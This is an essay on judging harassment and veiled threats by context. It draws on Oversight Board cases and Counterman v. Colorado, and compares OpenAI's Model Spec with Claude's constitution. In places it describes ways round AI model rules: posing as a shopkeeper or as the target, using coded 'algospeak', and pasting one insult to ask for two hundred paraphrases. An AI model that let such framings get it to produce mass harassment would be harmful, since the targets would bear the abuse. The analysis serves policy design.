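When someone sends a message to one named person, the target is usually obvious, unlike in the Knin cartoon, where viewers had to work out whom the rats stood for. The reader instead needs to know the relationship between the sender and the target. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) gives an example from Meta's platforms in which a woman greets a close friend on her profile with a sexual insult, and the friend takes it as affection. The same greeting can do harm if it comes from someone the recipient isn't close to, or from several people.

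Meta forbids the insult in all of these cases, whatever the sender intended, because it wants a minimum of safety for everyone. The rule also stops the two friends from joking with the word, which may be acceptable when the word is an insult nearly everywhere. Applied to a context-dependent phrase, the same rule would block far more harmless uses, because most people who use the phrase mean no harm.

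### Private people, public figures and people in danger

Meta adjusts its rules to the target mainly according to how public the person is. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. Some protections cover everyone, such as the bans on calling for a specific person's suicide and on repeated unwanted contact. People known mainly for their journalism or activism, or who became famous involuntarily, are also protected from dehumanizing comparisons and claims about their sex lives. Private adults can also have Meta remove an ordinary insult to their character if they report it themselves.

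These differences exist because people need to be able to criticize those who hold power, and their criticism is often rude. A voter who calls a senator a coward is taking part in politics. If the voter posts the same thing about a neighbor, hardly anyone has a reason to read it, and the neighbor has no press office to answer it. Public figures give up real protection in exchange. Under its bullying rule, Meta removes a call for an adult public figure's death only if the poster purposefully exposed that person to it, for example by tagging them.

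Meta requires private adults to report some insults themselves because a stranger can't tell whether the target minds. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) describes a video in which a woman confronts a transgender student, also a woman, in a university's women's bathroom. The caption called the student male. Nine users reported the post, but the student was not among them, so Meta left it up. Meta told the Board that it would have found that the post broke its rule on claims about gender identity if the student had reported it. The Board upheld the decision but worried about the burden on targets, and recommended that Meta let users designate someone to report for them.

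Deciding who counts as a public figure can be just as difficult. The other post in that decision named a transgender girl who had won a state-level race and called her a boy. Meta classed her as a voluntary public figure, partly because she had spoken to a school newspaper a year earlier. The Board found that the interview was not enough, but a majority reached the same classification because she had chosen to compete in an event that draws crowds and reporters. A minority answered that a child who enters a race isn't seeking fame, especially when the press is interested in her gender identity. The minority has the better argument, because the coverage made her well known but gave her none of the power that justifies harsher criticism of a politician. The classification determined whether the post broke Meta's rules, but Meta said it would have kept the post up as newsworthy either way.

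An AI model can't copy the self-reporting rule, because the target isn't in the conversation. The model can still consider how public the person is and whether the message concerns their public role. A joke about a minister's daughter involves a public figure but, unlike a joke about the minister's budget, doesn't concern the minister's public role.

Fame doesn't determine how much danger a target faces, since a famous human rights lawyer may walk home alone while an equally famous head of state is well guarded. When a target already faces violence, a post can do harm by encouraging someone other than its author to act. Amnesty International found that a Peruvian state program for protecting human rights defenders had registered 197 threats against defenders or their families, and confirmed that at least four defenders were killed in Peru in 2023. The Oversight Board had these figures when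 it considered a veiled threat, which is a threat made by implication, without threatening words.

### Two accusations of corruption

Meta treats a post as a veiled threat only if it has both a threat signal and a context signal. Threat signals include a coded statement made in retaliation, a threatening call to action, a reference to past violence, or a hint that the poster knows sensitive information about the target. A context signal can be confirmation from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence, a report from the target or their representative, or the fact that the target is a child.

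The Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* applies this test to a Facebook post from July 2024. A member of La Resistencia, a right-wing group with a record of intimidation and violence, posted a headshot of the leader of a human rights organization. Someone had altered it, probably with AI, so that blood ran down her face. In the caption, the user insinuated that non-governmental organizations (NGOs) were misusing foreign money and accused them of encouraging violent protests.

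Meta left the post up. It reasoned that the caption named no target and made no threat, and that the woman in the picture looked calm and was smiling slightly. It concluded that the picture meant she had "blood on her hands", which would make it political criticism. The Board rejected this in May 2025. Her hands weren't in the picture, and she was smiling because the original was a professional portrait, which Meta could have found with a simple online search. The Board also noticed that Meta had used the caption to interpret the picture but not the reverse. Together, they presented a list of grievances beside an identifiable woman with a head wound, which was the threat signal. For the context signal, the Board relied on documented attacks by La Resistencia that had followed similar accusations, and on a warning from one of the outside organizations that Meta calls Trusted Partners.

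Six months later, the Board reached the opposite conclusion in *Corruption Claims Involving Politician's Children*, a case from the Philippines about a post on Elizaldy Salcedo Co, then a congressman. The user showed pictures of Co's family and an airplane side by side, said the children had a Gulfstream jet in their names, and asked how anyone had paid for it. The caption also mentioned the family's safety and security and the family being "the price". It ended with a Tagalog sentence that Meta first translated as a promise to hunt Co down. According to Meta's *Corruption Claims Involving Politician's Children* (2025), the company left the post up but referred the case to the Board because it found the decision difficult.

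The Board's linguists said that the Tagalog sentence is literally a promise not to let someone live in peace, and that "We will not leave you alone" is a better translation. On that reading, the user was vowing to pursue the corruption claim and, in the remarks about the family, blaming Co for dragging his children into a scandal. The Board found neither a threat signal nor a context signal.

| | Peru | Philippines |
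|---|---|---|
| Accusation | NGOs misused foreign money and encouraged violence | A congressman hid a jet in his children's names |
| Picture | The target's portrait, altered to show a head wound | A family photo that Co had reportedly shared himself, and a plane |
| Alarming words | None addressed to the target | Remarks about the family's safety, and a vow not to leave Co alone |
| Person posting | An influential member of a group with a record of attacks | A user for whom the Board cited no ties to violence |
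| Position of the target | A human rights defender in a country where defenders face attacks | A legislator in a country where critics of politicians often face more danger than the politicians |
| Local advice | A Trusted Partner warned that violence could follow | Regional experts and linguists saw no threat |
| Views | About 1,000 | More than 1.7 million |
| Decision | Veiled threat | No threat |

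The main differences between the two posts were the picture of an injury and the record of the group behind it. Without the blood, the Peruvian post would have been an ordinary attack on NGOs, which the Board said it would permit. If a newspaper cartoonist had drawn the same woman with bloody hands, Meta's interpretation would have been much more plausible. A filter that looked for threatening words would have got both cases wrong, as would a rule that treated the more popular post as the more dangerous one.

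The Board applied the two signals less consistently than its conclusions suggest. It treated the Peruvian post as a call for retaliation over the alleged misdeeds of NGOs, but said the Philippine post was not retaliatory, even though that user also had a grievance about alleged misdeeds. The real difference was that only the Peruvian user showed violence. The Board also used local conditions to find both the threat signal and the context signal, so the test doesn't provide two independent checks. It works better as a reminder to look for both an implied harm and a reason to take it seriously.

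The children were the hardest part of the Philippine case because a target being a child is enough to count as a context signal. The Board decided that Co was the only target because the post did not name or address the children. Meta had reviewed the post after a contact at the House of Representatives complained, but it had not heard from Co, so the Board did not count the complaint as a report by the target. The Board warned that officials may invoke their children's safety to escape scrutiny. That warning is sound, though the remark about the family being the price could reasonably have frightened a parent.

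Meta lets only specialized teams apply this test. Ordinary reviewers can remove direct threats but aren't authorized to look for veiled ones, so the first reviewer of the Peruvian post was very unlikely to judge it correctly. Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) explains the policy with the example of a user who writes that somebody will pay for what they did and claims to know where to find them. The specialists would read the whole post and ask colleagues and outside contacts what they know about the user and the target. The Board had asked for a yearly assessment of how accurately Meta judges veiled threats, but Meta agreed only to study whether that was feasible. It didn't count how many posts it reviewed for veiled threats.

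An AI model has no specialists to consult in the middle of a conversation, but it may get the important information sooner than Meta did, because someone who wants a picture like the Peruvian one has to ask for the blood. If the user uploads a real woman's portrait, asks for a head wound and supplies a caption about her organization's crimes, the request contains the target, the injury and the grievance. The model would still have no information about the user's connection to La Resistencia.

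### Violent words that threaten nobody

The opposite mistake is to find a threat wherever someone uses violent words. The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) covers three posts from March 2023. In one, an opponent of abortion imagined its supporters telling unwanted children that they would kill them to spare them poverty. The other two mocked South Carolina legislators whose bill would have allowed the death penalty for people who have abortions. All three users attributed a phrase about killing to their opponents to accuse them of violence.

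Meta's classifier flagged the posts with low confidence and sent them to human reviewers. Six of the seven reviewers found a death threat. Meta reversed all three removals after the Board chose the cases, and attributed the mistakes to human error despite correct procedures. It couldn't say more because it doesn't ask these reviewers to record their reasons. The Board suggested that reviewers in Asia may have missed the American political context, and noted that Meta gave them no specific guidance on abortion posts.

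Asking whose voice each sentence was in and whether it threatened anyone would have settled these cases. The "we" in each post was a caricature of the other side, and the "you" was an imagined child or a hypothetical woman, so no reader was in danger from the person who posted it. The same questions apply to requests for satire, where users often ask a model to write in voices they despise.

The Board did not know whether the three errors were typical. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or covered 12.4 million Facebook posts and 7.7 million Instagram posts under its rule on violence. It later restored about 315,000 and 96,000 of them, or roughly 2.5% and 1.2%. These percentages don't give the error rate, since many people never appeal and Meta gets some appeals wrong. They also leave out the real threats that Meta missed. The Board was wary of telling Meta to allow more violent language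 without knowing how that would affect the doctors, judges and women who receive real threats in the same debate, so it asked for data instead.

One of the three users complained that people on social media had started to write "unalive" for "kill" to get past moderation. So when a filter penalizes ordinary speakers for using a word, they learn to use coded substitutes, known as algospeak, and using one is then no longer much evidence of bad intent.

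In some languages, a phrase that literally calls for death is a standard political slogan. In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", which Iranian protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta generally allowed users to wish for someone's death because it did not consider "death" a method of violence, but it told reviewers to remove the phrase if the target was on a confidential list of high-risk categories, which included heads of state, election candidates, people who had survived assassination attempts, activists and journalists.

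The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) found no threat in the post. The Board did not object to protecting people at high risk, including heads of state, but it objected that the reviewer had to remove the post no matter what else was in it. The Board considered the same two Farsi words far more serious in "Marg bar Salman Rushdie", because Khamenei's predecessor had issued a religious ruling calling for the novelist's death and people had recently tried to carry it out. The Board also distinguished the Iranian slogan from calls for a politician's death during the January 6 riot in Washington, since English speakers don't generally use "death to" as a figure of speech in politics and the politicians were plainly at risk.

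The phrase can be a slogan or a threat depending on who is named, so banning it would be too broad and always allowing it would be too permissive. Meta's list sensibly took the target into account, but it treated Khamenei the same as the activists his government was jailing. A better rule would also consider what speakers of the language usually mean by the phrase and whether anyone is likely to act on it.

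Meta was still making similar mistakes three years later. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) reverses four removals that Meta admitted were wrong.

- In a comment in Amharic, a user hoped for peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea and wrote that Eritrea's leader should be "eliminated". Meta decided that this meant removal from office, a common subject in the region's politics.
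- A Pakistani user wrote a prayer in Urdu about officials who sell government jobs. Meta's first translation had God drowning them, and its corrected translation had God damning them.
- A Ukrainian user told politicians that they would be judged and beaten harshly, by their actions and not their words. Meta took this as criticism of how they had handled the war.
- An Italian user, commenting on an art event in which performers played soccer with a replica of Francisco Franco's head, proposed doing the same with Mussolini's. The user added that they would send Mussolini's admirers to Piazzale Loreto, the Milan square where a crowd saw his corpse on display in 1945.

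The Italian comment is the closest of the four to a threat. Meta counted the square as a threat signal because of its history, but found no imminent risk to anyone. "Day of the Rope", one of the phrases sent to reporters in 2019, also refers to public killings. But strangers sent it to particular people who were already receiving death threats, while the Italian user meant admirers of a dead dictator in general.

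Translation also matters, because some of the alarming language in both the Pakistani and the Philippine posts came from Meta's English version. A model that reads Urdu or Tagalog well can avoid this problem, but if a user pastes in a translation and asks whether it is a threat, the model should ask for the original.

An insult, unlike a threat, can be sincere and still not amount to harassment. In January 2021, a Russian Facebook user called protesters supporting the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny mentally "slow" schoolchildren who were being used. Several people argued back. One, an elderly person who had been at the Saint Petersburg protest, described the crowd there and ended by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported the comment. Facebook did not object to "bot", but it removed the comment because "cowardly" was a negative claim about a private person's character.

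The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* found that Facebook had followed its own rule in removing the comment, but ordered it restored because the rule didn't let Facebook consider the rest of the exchange. The critic targeted by the comment had voluntarily joined a public argument and had been at least as rude. The Board also noted that academic definitions of bullying usually include repeated, willful attacks and an imbalance of power, whereas this comment was a single retort between strangers. It recommended that Facebook consider the social and political context of such claims. Meta's current list includes exceptions for criminal allegations and business reviews, but not for political argument.

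The self-reporting rule wrongly left up the bathroom video because the target had not complained, and wrongly took down a protester's reply because the target had complained. A complaint shows that the target objects to a post, but not that the post is harmful, since people also object when they lose an argument.

### Many senders, one target

Reporting someone's posts can itself be a form of harassment. *Rapid Moderation Misses Key Phrase*, from the digital rights group EFF, describes the case of Talia Jane, a journalist who had publicly accused another journalist of sexually harassing her in private messages on Twitter. People organized a mass reporting campaign to get her off the site. In May 2019 Twitter permanently suspended her for asking another user whether they wanted to "die on this hill", a common idiom about stubbornness. Twitter told her she had engaged in targeted harassment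 or incited it. She appealed and won. The campaign worked at first because Twitter examined her words but missed that the complaints about them were coordinated.

Meta has tried to write a rule about coordination. In *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a presentation for an internal policy meeting, staff acknowledged that large groups also contact one person as a form of activism, and that there was no widely accepted way to detect or measure brigading, their word for a group organizing against a target. Outside experts warned them that the same pile-on can include both spontaneous and organized behavior, as "learn to code" probably did.

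The presentation sorted coordination into three levels. Organic activity shows no evidence of planning. Directed coordination involves calls to action or encouragement, on the platform or elsewhere. Mobilized coordination involves extensive, covert or adversarial networks. Staff also considered who was behind the messages, how bad they were and who received them. A crowd writing to a corporation or a government counted as low impact, and one writing to a minor or a human rights defender as high impact.

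Meta's public rule lists conditions for removing "directed mass harassment" but doesn't define the term. Together, the presentation and Meta's reply to the Board's monkey emoji decision suggest a working definition in which many people target an individual after someone has called on or encouraged them to do so. In *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, Davis (2021) announced that Meta would remove such messages to people at heightened risk, even if a message on its own broke no rule. Meta needs additional information or context to act.

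- If the target is at heightened risk of offline harm, Meta removes directed mass harassment anywhere on its platforms. People at heightened risk include human rights defenders, minors, victims of violent events, election officials, dissidents targeted for their dissent, opposition figures in at-risk countries during elections, ethnic and religious minorities in conflict zones, and members of recognized at-risk groups.
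- For any other individual, Meta removes it only from personal spaces such as an inbox or profile. The messages must also break the bullying rules for private individuals, or be objectionable and based on a protected characteristic, such as race or religion.
- Meta disables accounts that take part in mass harassment by state-linked networks. It does the same for other adversarial networks if their messages break the rules for private individuals, attack a protected characteristic or are objectionable in the local context.

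These conditions would give the targets of a campaign like "learn to code" oddly unequal protection. Meta's human rights policy, as the Oversight Board quotes it, counts professional journalists as human rights defenders. If Meta applied that definition here, it could remove even the mild replies to a laid-off reporter. A laid-off accountant who got the same four hundred messages would probably have no such protection, because telling someone to learn programming doesn't break the rules for private individuals. The accountant would have to rely on the general rule against repeated unwanted contact, which does little when four hundred people each write once.

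*Malign Creativity* (2021), a Wilson Center study of online abuse of women in politics, describes coded language and constantly changing memes as the greatest obstacle to detecting such abuse. Users invented nicknames, altered spellings and put text into images. The researchers followed online discussion of 13 women politicians for about two months in late 2020 and found more than 336,000 abusive posts by over 190,000 users. They searched for terms they already knew, so their count would have missed newer codes. More than three quarters of the abuse concerned Kamala Harris, so the total is a poor guide to how much abuse a typical woman in politics receives.

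American courts have dealt with the related problem of many messages from one sender. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered the conviction of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were mundane, such as morning greetings. Others implied that he had been watching her, and a few expressed anger or told her to die. She became afraid to walk alone and canceled performances. Colorado prosecuted him under a stalking law that covers repeated communication, so the jury saw the whole series of messages. Even a morning greeting reads very differently when the recipient has repeatedly blocked the sender.

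The Supreme Court set the conviction aside for another reason. Colorado had been required to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The justices held, seven to two, that the First Amendment also requires proof that the sender was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. The Court didn't say how to assess the combined effect of mild messages, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed in her concurrence that the case combined threatening statements with repeated, unwanted contact.

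The ruling limits criminal punishment, and a developer doesn't need proof of recklessness before its model declines to write a message. But the idea of recklessness is useful when reading a request. A user who mentions that the recipient has blocked them, and asks for a friendly message to send from a new account, has shown that they know the contact is unwelcome. Even if the message is as pleasant as Counterman's morning greetings, the user is still asking for help evading a block.

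### What one request reveals about a campaign

Suppose three hundred people join a pile-on, and each asks a model for one joke about the same reporter. Each request arrives in a separate conversation and looks like it came from someone who read the news and wanted to be funny, which will be true of many of the users. The developer might notice from its records that hundreds of accounts had named the same person in one afternoon, but the model could block all three hundred requests only by refusing jokes about people in the news in general.

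An explicit threat is different, because one message is enough to judge it. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns the permanent ban of a user who posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. A user like this can do harm without anyone else taking part.

The organizer of a campaign is much easier to recognize than a participant, because the organizer has to ask for things that a person with one message to send has no use for:

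- many versions of a message for the same recipient, especially in different voices or from invented people;
- text for other people to send, together with the target's account name, phone number or address;
- wording meant to hide that the messages have a common source, or to get past a filter or a block;
- a schedule that makes the messages arrive together, or just after a layoff, a funeral or a court hearing;
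- messages to the target's relatives or employer about a quarrel that doesn't involve them;
- a stated aim such as frightening the person, driving them offline or getting their account suspended.

Most signs of targeted harassment have innocent explanations when they occur alone. A novelist may want forty hostile messages for a chapter about a pile-on, and a researcher may want them to test a classifier, but neither needs a real person's account name. A charity may ask for a template that thousands of supporters can send to a legislator. Such a campaign is organized, high in volume and aimed at one person, but it is also an ordinary part of democratic politics. The supporters write under their own names to an official's public address and ask for something the official can do, such as voting against a bill. If the organizer wants the letters to go to the legislator's daughter, or to come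 from invented constituents, ordinary campaigning no longer explains the request.

Instructions to conceal the source and statements of a wish to frighten someone are the strongest signs on the list, because few honest projects involve either. A large number of messages is weaker evidence by itself, but becomes serious when they all go to one private person. A request to have an account suspended needs a closer look, since someone who has received real abuse may want help writing an accurate report. Jane's attackers also filed reports, but they recruited many people to do it and their complaints were false.

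A campaign can also become apparent only gradually. A user may ask for one teasing reply to a former colleague, then another in a different style, then a third that sounds like an older woman. By the tenth request, the user mentions that the colleague has stopped answering. The replies may contain no rude words, so a model that judges only the latest request will approve all ten. A moderator who read Counterman's messages one at a time would likewise have approved most of them.

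## What the published rules for AI models say

Meta's rules apply to posts that people have already written, but AI developers need rules for a model that does the writing. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long public documents on how the models should behave. Neither company relies on a list of forbidden phrases. Both also have usage policies, which are rules for customers, not for the model.

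### The Model Spec and its versions

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, so the company reorganized its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. For a harassing message, those people include the target, who isn't in the conversation and can't object. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users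 and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27 includes worked examples on hate, abuse and ambiguous requests that show where the company set limits. OpenAI has revised the Spec more than once since then, including in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so anyone relying on the 2025 wording should check it against the current text. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a model may not behave as the company wants.

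### Hate and abuse

In the 2025 version, each rule had a level of authority. No user, developer or OpenAI system message could override a "root" rule. A "user" rule was a default that a user or developer could switch off by explicitly asking. The ban on hateful content was a root rule, but the ban on abuse was a user rule.

The root rule covered slurs, insults and dehumanizing language about groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It let the model discuss and quote such language for critical or educational purposes. In one example, a user asks for a sample of propaganda that likens an ethnic group to parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may give a short sample if it labels it as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it, but it breaks the rule if it repeats the slogan without critical framing. The Oversight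 Board similarly allowed for reporting and condemnation in its advice on "shaheed".

Two requests for a classified ad show how the two rules differ. Both users want a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn, but one adds "no parents" and the other adds "no white people". The model should write the first ad as requested and write the second without the phrase "no white people". OpenAI didn't count parents as a protected group.

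OpenAI's examples applied the root rule to majorities as well as minorities. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps or to help a user taunt a gay schoolmate. But it may argue that conversion therapy is harmful, because this criticizes a practice and not the members of a religion. The distinction is sound, but a moderator can misuse it, as Meta did when it treated the joke about the transgender flag as an attack on a concept.

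OpenAI's abuse rule required the model to avoid gratuitous abuse and harassment of individuals unless a user explicitly asked for it in a context that broke no other rule. OpenAI's example of the exception was a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model to roast him. The model should oblige, since the professor is both the user and the target. But the wording didn't limit the exception to people who ask for insults about themselves. Journalists are not a protected group, so only this default would have applied to insults about a laid-off reporter, and a user could have overridden it by explicitly asking for them.

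A sensible model might still decline based on OpenAI's general aim of minimizing harm, but the section on abuse gave it little guidance. Meta's rules on mass harassment offer similarly little guidance in the case of the laid-off accountant.

### Ambiguous requests

In its 2025 text, OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions when a request had both acceptable and unacceptable readings. A user who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders can lawfully trade shares rather than a warning about crime. OpenAI also told the model to refuse only when a rule required it. It tied this to intellectual freedom and worried that a model that avoids certain topics at scale could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

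The way a user frames a request can still change the answer. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper and called this "not ideal". It accepted the risk because almost any knowledge has some harmful use. It treated the deception as misuse by the user and said it might act against the account. The answer to the shopkeeper also leaves out detailed instructions, so a thief gains less by lying.

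A teacher who asks which phrases students are using to bully each other is in the same position as the shopkeeper. The model can explain the phrases and how to recognize them without writing messages aimed at a particular child. A student who wants a taunt that teachers won't notice is making a different request, even if the same phrase would appear in both answers.

The user's stated intent mattered even when the information was trivial. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, since this is school geometry and the user has asked for nothing more. If the user says they are building the bomb and need to buy enough explosives, the model should decline the same calculation. OpenAI reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. By the same reasoning, a model might write a wry reply to a layoff announcement but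 decline once the user says the aim is to frighten the reporter. The analogy is imperfect because OpenAI wrote this rule for illicit behavior, and a cruel message is often legal.

The 2025 Spec also barred the model from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A harasser can give an innocent answer, so the question mostly inconveniences honest people, even when a phrase's meaning depends on circumstances. The model could still ask for details it needed to do the task well. For example, if someone wanted a joke for a colleague who had just lost a job, the model could ask how well the two knew each other to get the tone right.

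The current Spec has a new section on context, including memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when a situation is unclear or sensitive, or before a costly action. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. An agent that posts replies for a user has a similar reason to check before sending a taunt to someone the user has never mentioned, because the target may read it before anyone can delete it.

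### Disguised content and pasted text

In its 2025 text, OpenAI treated disallowed content the same way when it was disguised, such as in cipher or written backwards. This works well for codes that replace a hateful word. If a user asks for a comment that compares Black people to apes, replacing the noun with a monkey emoji doesn't make the comment acceptable. Meta's reviewers needed the same principle in the Irish case. But the rule doesn't cover "learn to code", because that phrase doesn't disguise a hateful message.

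OpenAI made an exception for text that the user supplies. The model could translate, summarize, classify or paraphrase such text even if it would not have written the text itself. Reporters who want a threat translated and moderators who sort comments depend on this exception. OpenAI reasoned that the extra risk is minimal because the user already has the text and other tools can do most of these tasks.

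That reasoning fails when a user asks for many messages. A user could paste one insult aimed at a reporter and ask for two hundred paraphrases. OpenAI's list of permitted tasks included paraphrasing, and every version would derive from the user's own text, but the user did not already have two hundred messages. OpenAI restricted the exception to "limited requests", which gives a model some grounds to decline, but it didn't say whether that meant a limit on quantity. A policy writer who adopts this exception should make the quantity limit explicit.

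### When the target decides

The 2025 Spec's clearest rule about targets concerned political persuasion. The model could write a persuasive speech for a general audience on why a candidate was the best choice in an election. It could not write a letter that exploited the user's knowledge of their neighbor John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Instead, it was supposed to offer to write a persuasive letter that wasn't personally targeted.

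OpenAI also anticipated that people could get around the rule by pretending to be the intended recipient of a personalized letter. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning toward one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other side and relevant information, without tailoring the persuasion to him. A harasser could likewise pretend to be the target and ask for a roast, which the professor example would seem to allow.

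The rule has two weaknesses as a model for harassment policy. It covered only political views, so a letter that used John's insecurities to mock him for losing his job would have fallen under the much weaker rule on abuse. It also covered demographic groups very broadly. One of OpenAI's forbidden examples is a letter to 32-year-old Black men in favor of abortion bans, with no mention of fear or deception. Campaigns have long addressed voters by age and background, often honestly.

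Even so, the rule doesn't mention any words, so nobody can evade it by inventing new ones, as they could with a list of phrases. A tester can also check it by changing only the target of a request. OpenAI's privacy rule worked similarly. Under it, the model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal cell number, even though she is a public figure.

### What usage policies add

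Usage policies let a developer act on what customers do with a model's output. OpenAI (2025) gave spamming and scamming as examples of misuse that is hard to prevent through the model's behavior, because the harm depends on what happens to the text afterward. It said it mainly handled such misuse at the level of the whole system. System-level enforcement is a reasonable way to handle a pile-on in which three hundred people each ask for one joke, but it is a poor reason for a model to help an organizer who asks for all the messages in one conversation and says where they will be sent.

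In 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all prohibited harassment in general terms. Such a broad prohibition gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't help a model decide whether a particular joke is harassment.

A usage policy can also be stricter than the rules for the model. OpenAI's policies at the time of the 2025 Spec prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. On a plain reading, this ruled out even a charity's template letter to a legislator. Because OpenAI prohibited both letter-writing campaigns and pile-ons, it did not have to distinguish between them.

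### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026, replacing a document from 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company had found that Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new document is 84 pages long and addresses Claude directly. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an attempt to instill values by explaining the reasons for them. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses it in training, including to create training data and rank responses. The company kept some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but harassment is not among them, so Claude has to weigh it case by case.

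*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context and choose the response that would be best across all of them. How much a rare malicious sender should count depends on how bad the harm would be.

People who ask what "Day of the Rope" means might include reporters who have received the phrase, worried parents, moderators, students and readers who have come across it in an article. An extremist who uses the phrase already knows what it means, so explaining it helps nearly everyone who asks and gives almost nothing to the few who mean harm. By contrast, few honest people seem likely to ask for two hundred replies to a named reporter, to be sent from several accounts, and writing those replies would greatly help the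 dishonest people who asked.

OpenAI asked its model to assume good intentions and take the most charitable reasonable view of one user, while Anthropic asks Claude to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same request. The two approaches usually give the same answer, but Anthropic's lets a model decline a dangerous request without concluding that this particular user is malicious. It also suits a pile-on somewhat better, because a model that writes a cruel joke about a reporter for one participant will probably write one for the other 299, so it should consider the total effect of agreeing.

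The exercise depends on the model guessing accurately who is asking, and the mix of people asking can change within hours. On the morning before the layoffs in January 2019, someone requesting a joke built around "learn to code" would most likely have had no thought of harassing a reporter. By that evening, more of the people asking would have had a reporter in mind, and a model that didn't know about the layoffs would misjudge who they were.

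The constitution also warns strongly against needless refusal, and treats an unhelpful answer as a loss rather than a safe choice. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, assume bad intent on thin evidence, add unnecessary caveats, lecture people who didn't ask for moral advice, or avoid fiction and hypothetical questions. Several of these mistakes are likely with context-dependent phrases, because a phrase's bad reputation is thin evidence about the person using it, and a novelist writing about a pile-on needs the characters to be cruel.

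### Comparing the documents

| | Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on a list of phrases? | No. Disguised content counts as the content itself | No. Claude judges the request in context |
| Does the target matter? | Yes. Protected groups had a fixed rule, other individuals had a default that users could lift, and political persuasion had its own rule | Yes, as one consideration among several, including how vulnerable the people involved are |
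| Does it protect groups symmetrically? | Yes in its examples, which included Christians and white people as well as minorities | It asks for fairness but also gives weight to the safety of vulnerable groups |
| What should the model do when unsure? | Assume good intentions and help, without questioning the user to decide whether to refuse | Consider everyone who might plausibly be asking and choose the best overall response |

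The difference over protected groups could affect how models answer. Under OpenAI's examples, a demeaning joke about one religion is as unacceptable as the same joke about another. Anthropic's two considerations can conflict, because a joke about a group currently facing violence may do more damage than a similar joke about a secure group. Meta applies this reasoning when it gives extra protection to people at heightened risk.

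Treating all groups the same is easier to test, since an evaluator can swap the groups and check whether the answer changes. Considering how vulnerable each group is reflects harm more realistically, but it could let a model favor the groups its developer sympathizes with under the label of risk assessment. Anthropic's approach is defensible only if the model would reason the same way when the politics are reversed, which developers try to measure with tests of political bias.

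### Fixed rules or judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in what they want a model to fall back on when no rule clearly applies. Commentators often contrast the two companies' documents. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as a document about character, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened the gap. Nolan (2026) similarly reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules. Neither company relies entirely on one method, though. OpenAI tells its model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and Anthropic has absolute prohibitions.

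The argument for fixed rules is that people can predict and check them. OpenAI (2025) argued that a model can't practically derive every answer from high-level principles mid-conversation, and that trying makes its behavior less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave. If a model refuses to help with a joke, a user who can read the rule can argue that the model misapplied it. Askell and colleagues concede that rules make violations easier to identify and make it harder to talk a model into bad behavior.

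The usual objection to written rules is that the people who write them can't foresee every case. Nobody at Meta foresaw the Polish pun about curtains. Harassers can also read published rules and write around them. These objections are strongest against rules about words. A rule against writing many messages for a user to send to one private person under invented names would still apply if harassers adopted new codes. Applying it would still take some judgment, because a user may describe the target without naming them.

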